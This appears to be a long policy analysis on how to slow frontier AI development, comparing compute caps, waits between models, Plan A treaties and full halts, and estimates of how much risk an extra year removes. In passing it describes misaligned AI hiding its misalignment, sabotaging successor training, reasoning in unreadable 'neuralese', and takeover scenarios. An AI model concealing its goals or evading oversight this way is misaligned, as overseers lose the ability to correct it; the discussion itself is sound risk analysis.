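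A cap also tends to add time too early. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Larsen and Dean work, finds that a constant cap adds most of its time at relatively low capability levels, before the later stages when extra time is likely to matter more.

Ending a cap could be abrupt. A company that went from 15% back to 64% would have more than four times as much computing power for capabilities research the next day, not counting any chips it had bought during the cap. Its researchers would also have kept finding ways to run models more efficiently.

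### Slowing down alone

Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

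Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the rest of its research. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model to estimate that this delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities worldwide by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the figure is a slight underestimate.

One company can't delay transformative AI by much more than its lead, even if it stops completely. If a company three months ahead of its closest rival stops for a year, the delay is about three months, and a company that chose not to stop then takes the lead. Amodei hopes rivals will copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. If they do, a short pause by one company could lead to a longer one across the industry.

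A country can delay for longer. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so a halt in the United States would slow China too. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again, but it would have little lead left for a second pause.

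*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, extra chips increasingly mean extra researchers, so the United States might let China catch up on models and still pull ahead later. Parrack writes that this could fail if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls break down.

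Poor security makes a lead worth less. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. AI Futures Project argues that if companies slowed down while improving their security, the United States might end up with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

The group is confident that aggressive slowing should start by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start slowing now. Starting early uses up some of the lead on less capable systems, but by the time everyone agrees that the milestone has arrived, developers may already have passed a more dangerous one.

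### Waits between models

According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, but didn't specify when to use them.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

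The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

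Chip-building, training, sales and safety research all continue during a wait. Only the loop in which each model helps build the next one slows down. Lifland estimated the effect if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
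| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The delay grows between the two milestones because AI is doing more of the research by the later one. A wait therefore puts more of its delay late in takeoff than a cap does. A wait also has its largest effect if takeoff is fast, which is when a slowdown matters most.

In the summer, AI Futures Project suggested that developers wait about nine months before using a new model for AI research. The public would then usually have the model before its developer could use it for research, the reverse of normal practice. A long wait would also delay when an AI system could sabotage its successor's training. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as equal to or slightly better than waits, and a combination of the two as ideal, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait does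 more in the long run.

The length of a wait limits the size of the jump when it ends. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time holds, companies could switch to research assistants with about 1.8 times the time horizon after a 90-day wait, and almost six times after a nine-month wait.

### Objections to the company proposals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs but the many firms building small custom models can't. Writing from a different political position, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race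 when Amodei proposed slowing it.

Sacks's objection is stronger against audits and risk assessments than against the wait, which places no burden on a small firm that never trains a frontier model. But the wait could still benefit the leading firms, because making all of them wait equally makes it harder for the one in third place to overtake the others.

Some people who want a much longer slowdown also worry about regulatory capture. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that let a company deploy a model once it convinces auditors that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a proper safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue as before with official approval. Such rules might also stop development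 too late, since a company could be much closer to danger than it thinks.

AI Futures Project called a limit on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system, though its proposal warned that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game. A few months later, it published Westover's criticism. The group now prefers caps on computing power, which auditors can measure.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks companies need to stop altogether, and he dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Lifland also sees some value in the wait, as practice for a longer one.

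None of this is law. VandeHei and Allen point out that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI's leaders had, however, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

### AI 2040: Plan A

An agreement between governments could delay transformative AI by much more than a year. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen says the aim is for the final stretch to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

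In the scenario, countries declare their chips and let inspectors check them. Companies hold AI near the level of the best human experts and stop improving their software just short of an intelligence explosion. They keep building chips, selling AI services and using AI for safety research, so the economy still roughly doubles every year. Researchers may study new algorithms but have to publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

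The paper favors adding chips over improving software because extra chips let people use more capable AI without giving up a way to supervise it. A large model can write out its reasoning in ordinary words, which a person or another AI system can read. A smaller model of equal ability may need to reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can follow.

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. Kokotajlo had already revised the estimate of Plan A's chances by the time of his Lawfare podcast interview.

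### Dry tinder

The chips that make Plan A useful also make it dangerous to abandon. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares them to a structure that people build to control a fire, but build out of something that burns easily. In the scenario, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which gives

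speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (about 25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

The first years of the pause add most of this danger. Computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033, so each extra year makes a later explosion about three times faster. Growth then drops to roughly 60% a year, and each extra year makes an explosion about 40% faster. Banned algorithms also accumulate, and because researchers have published them, a country that broke the deal could start using them almost at once.

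This makes the pause less stable. A project that cheated could have superintelligence within a week, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to go first. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

AI Futures Project knew about the problem and proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address it. The United States would put nearly all its data centres somewhere China could easily strike, such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without continued permission from the other. If one country cheated, the other would withdraw permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

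Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting the violation might take several days, by which time the explosion could be over or the cheater could have copied its models elsewhere. Destruction might also take too long if the cheater had disabled the shutdown mechanism. Forethought worries most that the injured country would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage the threatened response, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would know that it would lose its own. To stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the injured country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, so carrying out the threat would wipe out most of the physical economy.

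Forethought suggests having reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. As an alternative to Plan A, it also suggests that governments ban new chip factories and data centres while developers improve software slowly. Less tinder would accumulate, but secret projects could steal software advances more easily than chips, and developers would reach neuralese sooner. Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer, but it leans toward improving software first because governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they had built.

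A contributor to *AI 2040* made a similar case in the replies to AI Futures Project's announcement, guessing that heavy limits on chip supply alone could add 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo accepted this as one of about five plans that compete with Plan A.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall. How much the extra chips built during a deal matter depends on the extinction risk without one. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10% because a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion, a deal that allows more chips to be built and then collapses could raise the risk a lot.

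### How long agreements last

Plan A would need to hold for about ten years. Arms control gives some idea of how likely that is, and several important agreements have ended:

| Agreement | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 (13 years) | Japan withdrew |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 (under 3 years) | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 (30 years) | The United States withdrew |
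| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 (31 years) | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2011–2026 (15 years) | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 (2 years) | The United States withdrew |

Four of the six lasted at least ten years. The list also leaves out agreements that are still in force, such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The two that lasted less than ten years were the least formal. The test moratorium was a set of parallel promises, and the United States never ratified the Iran deal as a treaty.

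An agreement can stay in force while a member secretly breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. The convention survived, and the cheating didn't give the Soviet Union control of the world. A single secret intelligence explosion might end an AI agreement and give the cheater that control, so the agreement has to prevent nearly all cheating for as long as it lasts.

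The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for a pause during which the capacity for rapid progress builds up. The Soviet Union prepared for new tests while the moratorium held, and within two months of resuming them it had exploded the largest bomb ever built. After the naval treaty ended, by contrast, new battleships took years to build, and other countries could see them under construction.

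Suppose an AI agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and so about a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% with no deal, 10% if the deal holds and 80% if it collapses, the deal lowers the overall risk from 50% to 38%. If those risks are instead 10%, 5% and 50%, the same deal raises the overall risk from 10% to 23%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who consider AI fairly safe by default can reasonably fear a fragile pause more than no pause.

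### A full halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt AI development earlier, while it is further from superintelligence. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and monitor their use. The coalition would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using present AI systems. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, which might take decades.

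If a halt collapsed, developers would start from weaker models than under Plan A. They would also have fewer new algorithms if the research ban had worked. Chips could still accumulate if governments let factories keep making them for existing uses.

The research ban addresses one reader's objection to Plan A, that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader would restrict how researchers share their findings, but Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and whether a system is safe. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret.

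People also disagree about which plan gives safety researchers more useful time. Under Plan A, they spend about a decade with expert-level AI and enormous computing power. Under a halt, they may get much longer, but only with models like today's. Bostrom's assumed speeds allow a rough comparison. If holding AI at expert level counts as the pause in his model, ten years of it would remove about 62% of the remaining risk at the slower of his two speeds for that pause. A halt at today's level, removing 5% of the remaining risk each year, would take about 19 years to remove as much.

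The halt does better if alignment depends on theoretical work that has to be done in sequence. The 25-year projects in Soares's example would succeed under a 30-year halt but fail if superintelligence arrived in 2040, unless AI could shorten them. One reader added that theorists hardly need chips, so Plan A's data centres would mostly help the people whose work is dangerous.

Another suggested using a long halt to raise human intelligence, arguing that people today may be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo thinks raising the whole population's intelligence is almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60, but he calls MIRI's approach a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

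Lifland would start with an immediate pause in AI research while the United States tried to negotiate either agreement with China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position, and would rather adjust the speed of development as conditions change. The different means of delay preserve different benefits of extra time:

| Means of delay | Time for training, theory and law | Time with near-final systems | Computing power for safety | Danger when it ends |
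|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower technical progress | Yes | A little | No extra | Low |
| Limits on chip production | Yes, possibly decades | A little | Less than otherwise | Low at first, since factories take time to build |
| Cap on capabilities research | About a year | A little | Much more | High, since chips can switch back at once |
| One company pausing | Almost none | Weeks, if it pauses late | More at that company | Low, but rivals may be ahead |
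| One country spending its lead | About a year | Up to a year, if it waits until late | More, if rules require it | Little lead left for another pause |
| 60–90 day waits between models | A few months | A few months | No extra | Low |
| Plan A | About ten years | About ten years | Very much more | Very high |
| MIRI's halt | Possibly decades | None | No extra | Moderate, depending on how many chips remain |

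## Published estimates of what extra time is worth

Many people have published estimates of the risk from AI, but very few have said how much an extra year or two would change it. The most explicit figure comes from a 2025 discussion between Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett. Barnett opposes pausing AI and co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

### Greenblatt's two-year pause

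Greenblatt estimated that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover "by around 1/2 or maybe 1/3". The fractions refer to the share of the risk removed, as they do later in the discussion, when Greenblatt works out what "reduction" would justify a year's delay. The starting risk was about 30% if transformative AI arrives, so the pause would lower it to 15% or 20%.

The pause would begin when AI systems can do all the work that safety requires, and it would stop only the growth of their general ability. Companies could keep selling AI and finding new uses for it. They might also be allowed to train cheaper or faster models, as long as these weren't much more capable.

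Greenblatt's main reason for wanting the pause is that takeoff could be very fast. AI might go from matching human experts at AI research to far surpassing them in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. Developers would then have only a few months with systems capable of taking over safety research before having to hand it over to them. The handed-over work would include open-ended tasks whose results people can't check directly, and nobody would have had time to see how such systems behave when trusted with them.

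Greenblatt expects developers, by default, to put perhaps 7% of their effort into alignment during those few months. With the pause, they could put in perhaps 70% for two years. That is about a hundred times as much alignment work, since both the time and the share of effort are ten times larger.

The claimed fall in risk is modest compared with that increase. In the power-law model used earlier, a hundredfold increase in work halves the risk if the exponent is 0.15 and cuts it by a third if the exponent is 0.09. With the earlier exponent of 0.5, it would cut the risk by 90%. Counting research done before the final months makes the increase smaller. Greenblatt expects a lot of this research but thinks it may not carry over to the final systems. If this research is worth ten times the work that developers would do in the final months by default, the pause multiplies the total by ten, and an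 exponent of 0.30 is needed to halve the risk.

Some of the benefit comes from effort rather than time, and a company could get that part without pausing by moving most of its staff and chips to alignment. With the exponent of 0.15, a two-year pause that left alignment effort at 7% would remove 29% of the risk, or about 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the full proposal.

It also isn't obvious how much of the benefit belongs to each year. If "a few months" means a tenth of two years, there are at least three ways to divide it:

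| Fall in takeover risk, in percentage points | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Divided evenly | 5–7.5 | 5–7.5 |
| Same share of the remaining risk each year | 5.5–8.8 | 4.5–6.2 |
| Power law, with 70% effort from the start | 8.7–13.4 | 1.3–1.6 |

The last row seems closest to Greenblatt's reasoning, because the first year makes the largest difference to how much work developers can do. If so, a one-year pause would bring most of the benefit of a two-year one.

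### Barnett's objections

Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would lower it meaningfully. In Barnett's view, safety research depends on feedback from building and using AI in the real world, which a pause would interrupt. Barnett also thought that the theoretical research associated with LessWrong, the forum hosting the discussion, had done almost nothing to make existing systems safe, and worried that enforcing a pause would give governments too much power.

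Greenblatt replied that a very fast takeoff would interrupt the feedback too, because researchers would have no time to learn from one system before the next arrived. The proposed pause would let real-world use continue. Greenblatt wanted at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. If takeoff looked likely to take that long anyway, nobody would need to slow down.

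Greenblatt answered that nearly everyone in the field already shared Barnett's pessimism about theory. By Greenblatt's count, none of the forum's 32 top-rated AI posts in 2024 was theoretical research, and about seven were empirical. Another participant objected that Greenblatt had defined theory too narrowly. Greenblatt added that people who doubt the value of early research should expect more of the useful work to happen late, which makes a late pause more attractive. On government power, Greenblatt thought a fast takeoff would concentrate power more than a short slowdown would, because others would have less time to stop someone from using AI to stage a coup.

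Greenblatt and Barnett started from similar estimates of extinction risk. Greenblatt gave transformative AI an 85% chance of arriving in the same period, takeover a 30% chance if it did, and extinction a 25% chance after a takeover. Multiplying these gives about 6%, compared with Barnett's 4%. On Greenblatt's figures, the two-year pause would reduce the chance of extinction by 2 to 3 percentage points.

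Barnett and Greenblatt also had different pauses in mind. Pausing AI for one year today could barely reduce the risk, even if pausing for two years just before a fast takeoff would halve it. Even if they agreed on how much a pause would lower takeover risk, they would value the reduction differently. Barnett thinks that advanced AI systems will probably matter morally and doesn't particularly favour humans over them, whereas Greenblatt thinks a future run by misaligned AI would probably be far worse than it could have been.

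A much higher starting risk doesn't necessarily make a year more valuable. Another participant in the discussion gave a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, a 90% chance that superintelligence would follow, and at least a 90% chance that people would then lose control, which together imply about a 40% chance of losing control. This participant thought alignment was impossible, so extra research wouldn't help, but still supported delay because people would have more good years first.

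### Estimates for ten years

One writer on alignment guessed that ten extra years might raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points, or an average of 2.5 points a year, for example from 1% to 26% or from 50% to 75%. The writer acknowledged that it usually makes more sense to scale a probability than to add to it, but thought addition might fit better here because researchers have done so little work. The remaining risk would fall by about 3% a year in the first example and 7% a year in the second.

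The same writer warned against trusting anyone's figures, since people with similar expertise, such as Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, give very different odds. Another participant reported that mathematicians tend to think alignment would take hundreds of years. If they are right, ten years might achieve very little. The writer replied that mathematics probably isn't the best tool, because language models already follow instructions in ordinary language.

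Daniel Kokotajlo also estimates the time needed in years rather than months. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says people will more likely than not lose control of AI under present conditions. A capable misaligned system might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each problem. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Kokotajlo expects all this to take more than a year.

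Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough to solve the problem, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. But if developers had a billion trustworthy AI researchers that thought a hundred times faster than people, those researchers might plausibly solve it in a few years. On this view, some years matter mainly because developers can use them to build such researchers safely.

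Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's Plan A at 15%. Subtracting that from a risk of over 50% and dividing by the plan's ten years of delay would give a benefit of at least 3.5 percentage points a year, but the two risks are of different outcomes. The 15% is for total catastrophe, while the higher figure is for loss of control, which people might survive. Plan A also makes companies publish their research and spreads AI across more companies and countries, so the delay doesn't account for the whole difference.

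### Plans A to E

The same problem affects a set of estimates by Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The five plans differ in how much political will they require, and each leaves a different amount of lead time for safety work:

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
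| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Dividing the difference by ten years gives 6.8 percentage points a year, but that is a poor estimate of what a year is worth because the plans differ in more than time. Going from Plan E to Plan D adds a team that is trying to prevent a takeover but hardly any time, so any added safety comes from the team's effort. Under Plan A, governments that could agree to a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend far more on safety and accept stricter rules.

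Effort alone might account for a very large fall in takeover risk. In another discussion, one participant guessed that the risk could drop from 50% to 5% if developers did a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine learning research at the right time, and did it very well. That tenfold reduction is close to the elevenfold difference between Plans E and A. Another participant disagreed with this approach and wanted researchers to learn how to build a limited form of AGI properly instead of relying on a late rush.

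Greenblatt thinks most safety work should focus on Plans C and D, in which a few months and the decisions of company staff matter most. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's rough draft of what a responsible company should do under Plan C. They assume the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of them, but still consider a misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome".

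In the draft, the company pauses once its AI is capable enough to take over safety research. It spends most of its lead on the pause and saves the rest so that the AI systems have time to proceed carefully after the handoff. An extra month of lead may therefore add less than a month to the pause.

Several years would make new options possible, including one the draft considers, whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain in software. This might take three to five years with powerful AI and a massive effort, though the estimate has very low confidence. Emulated people could work at the speed of AI, so developers wouldn't have to trust AI judgement on problems they can't check. The draft describes the option as almost hopeless under Plan C. If emulation worked, the year in which it became feasible could be worth much more than the year before.

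### The value of a future without takeover

In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor estimated how good the future would be if AI didn't take over, and how this depends on when AI fully automates AI research. Their scale runs from 0 for a future after a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. For simplicity, they treated the value of the future as the chance of getting close to the best one.

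The estimate of that chance is the product of four probabilities. The first is that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources. The second is that the world avoids other major catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. The third is that enough people with good values have power. The fourth is that people think those values through without serious mistakes and reach workable bargains with those who disagree.

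| Value if AI research is fully automated by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both authors think arrival in 2035 would be best. Arrival in 2027 scores lower mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely, and arrival in 2045 mainly because China and other authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence.

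Multiplying these figures by the chance of avoiding a takeover lets us compare them with takeover risk. Suppose the chance of takeover is 30% in both 2027 and 2035. On Taylor's estimates, arrival in 2035 instead of 2027 would then be worth as much as lowering the 2027 takeover risk from 30% to 10%. On MacAskill's, it would be worth more than eliminating the 2027 risk. But both sets of estimates imply that arrival in 2045 would be worse than arrival in 2035, even if the extra ten years eliminated a 30% takeover risk.

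MacAskill and Taylor would not want anyone to rely on that result. They had first expected later arrival to be better, and they say that a slightly different model, or making the same estimates on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the most important point is that the calculation needs to include the value of a future without takeover.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of a delay, because the worlds it compares differ in more than timing. If AI research is still not fully automated in 2034, AI has probably turned out to be hard to build, which makes a slower takeoff more likely. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover risk to be lower with longer timelines partly for this reason, though they don't estimate by how much. Governments that delayed AI from 2027 to 2035 wouldn't make it harder to build, so they would gain eight years but not necessarily a slower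 takeoff.

### What surveys can add

A survey could ask researchers how the chance of solving alignment depends on the lead time that developers spend during takeoff. Larsen said that the AI Futures Project was attempting such a survey among the people whose views on the question it respected most. Larsen expected the chance of success to be substantially higher with years or decades of lead time than with none. No results seem to have appeared.

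Existing surveys mostly measure the starting risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some respondents counted a future run by AI as disempowerment only if it preserved few human values, so they weren't all estimating the same outcome.

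The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, so they were more worried than most experts. One critic guessed that the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. Estimates varied far more in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which surveyed a wider group of subject experts and skilled forecasters. The middle 90% of their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, not counting seven people who answered zero.

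Estimates from well-known people in AI fall within that range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction from AI, and that Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. These estimates don't show what an extra year is worth, because Hubinger and Hinton could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether anyone can reduce it.

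In the February survey, respondents who expected AGI later tended to give lower risk estimates (a correlation of −0.25), which is weak evidence about the value of extra time. If their forecasts followed a bell curve, someone who expected AGI one year later would have given a risk about 1.6 percentage points lower on average. But this compares different people, not the same person's answers about two dates, and people who expect AGI later may also think that takeoff will be slow or that AI is less dangerous in general. Differences in expected dates also account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

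Respondents also leaned slightly toward spending less on misaligned AI takeover, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more. Asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, well behind policy and advocacy. This could mean they think an extra year would do more good through politics than through research, but they weren't asked about time.

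### The estimates in one unit

A few of these estimates can be converted to a yearly fall in risk. Bostrom's assumed speeds before AGI and during a late pause are included for comparison, with a starting risk of 20%.

| Estimate | Outcome | Percentage points per year | Share of remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: two-year late pause with ten times the effort | Takeover | 5–7.5 | 18–29% |
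| The same pause with no extra effort (power law) | Takeover | 2.8–4.4 | 10–16% |
| Barnett: one-year pause | Extinction | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Writer on alignment: ten extra years | Failure of alignment | 2.5 | 3–7% |
| Bostrom: a year before AGI | Catastrophe from AI | 1–2 | 5–10% |
| Bostrom: first year of a late pause | Catastrophe from AI | 8.6 | 43% |

The two rows for Greenblatt's pause are averages over two years. The table omits Plans A to E and Kokotajlo's figures because they combine time with other changes, and Forethought's estimate because it doesn't measure takeover risk.

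Differences in starting risk explain some of the spread. Halving the risk lowers it by 7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of the February survey and by 25 points at the 75th. They explain much less of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Barnett, whose extinction estimates are about 2 points apart.

The expected speed of takeoff is the more important of the two. Suppose developers would normally have about two and a half months with systems that can do safety research. With the exponent of 0.15, extending this to two years removes 29% of the risk, even without extra effort. If a slow takeoff already gives them two years, adding another two removes only 10%.

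The timing of the extra years makes a similar difference. Two extra years before AGI would lower a 30% risk by about 3 percentage points at the slower of Bostrom's two rates of risk reduction for that period, compared with 10 to 15 points for Greenblatt's late pause. An early pause could increase the risk if it used up the lead needed for a late one.

The returns to extra work have the least evidence behind them. With a starting risk of 30% and a hundred times as much work, an exponent of 0.05 reduces the risk by 6 percentage points, and an exponent of 0.5 reduces it by 27. Barnett might expect roughly the lower figure or less, because he doubts that research is productive during a pause. Kokotajlo's view suggests that the exponent could change, with progress slow until AI researchers are trustworthy and much faster afterwards.

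The effects of these disagreements multiply. Someone who puts the risk at 14% and expects a slow takeoff would value two extra years at about 1.4 percentage points, using the exponent of 0.15 and no extra effort, while someone who puts it at 50% and expects a fast takeoff would value them at almost 15 points.

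## The costs and risks of waiting a year

About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. The yearly figure is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If advanced AI led to cures for most diseases and for ageing, waiting a year would delay those cures by a year. People would also stay poorer for a year longer and face another year of risk from wars, pandemics and other dangers that a safe AI system might help prevent.

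In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated, so waiting for a better surgeon is sensible only up to a point.

Most of the deaths caused by a year's delay would come after the delay ends, among people who die in the last year before the cures arrive and would have lived if everything had happened a year sooner. Many of those who die during the delay would have died anyway, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

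### A rule for when to stop waiting

Binder proposed a simple model of the trade-off in 2021, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites. A safe launch ends all other dangers and an unsafe one ends humanity, so

chance of success = S × A

where S is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity before the launch, and A is the chance that the launch is safe. Each year of waiting reduces S by a fraction h, the background hazard, and increases A as safety research advances. Waiting raises the chance of success as long as

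(yearly rise in A) / A > h

If the transition risk is p and falls by a fraction r each year, then A is 1 − p and rises by r × p a year. The condition for waiting becomes p > h / (h + r), so h / (h + r) is the highest risk worth accepting at launch.

Suppose the transition risk is 20% and falls continuously at 10% a year. Launching now succeeds 80% of the time. The best wait depends almost entirely on the hazard:

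| Yearly background hazard | Success after waiting one year | Best wait | Success after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 79.9% | None | 80% |
| 0.8% | 81.3% | 10 years | 86% |
| 0.1% | 81.8% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.003% | 81.9% | 65 years | 99.8% |

The 2.5% hazard is one divided by 40, the average number of years people alive today have left. It suits someone who cares only about living to see the benefits, for whom dying alone is as bad as dying with everyone else. The 0.8% hazard is the share of people who die each year. The two lower hazards are for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and reflect different estimates of the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.

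With a 2.5% hazard, the rule slightly favours launching now. Waiting a year lowers the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, so getting the date wrong by a year hardly matters. With a 0.1% hazard, launching now instead of waiting 30 years lowers the chance of success by 16 percentage points.

Under this rule, one government's interests can also differ from everyone else's. A government that believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the transition risk fell to about 9%. If the background risk to humanity as a whole is 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the transition risk falls to 1%. A new safety technique that cuts the transition risk from 15% to 8% could therefore do harm if it persuades that government to launch decades too early.

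### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts years of life instead of the chance of success. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years as long as

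(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of universal death below 97%. The result depends on the extreme longevity. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

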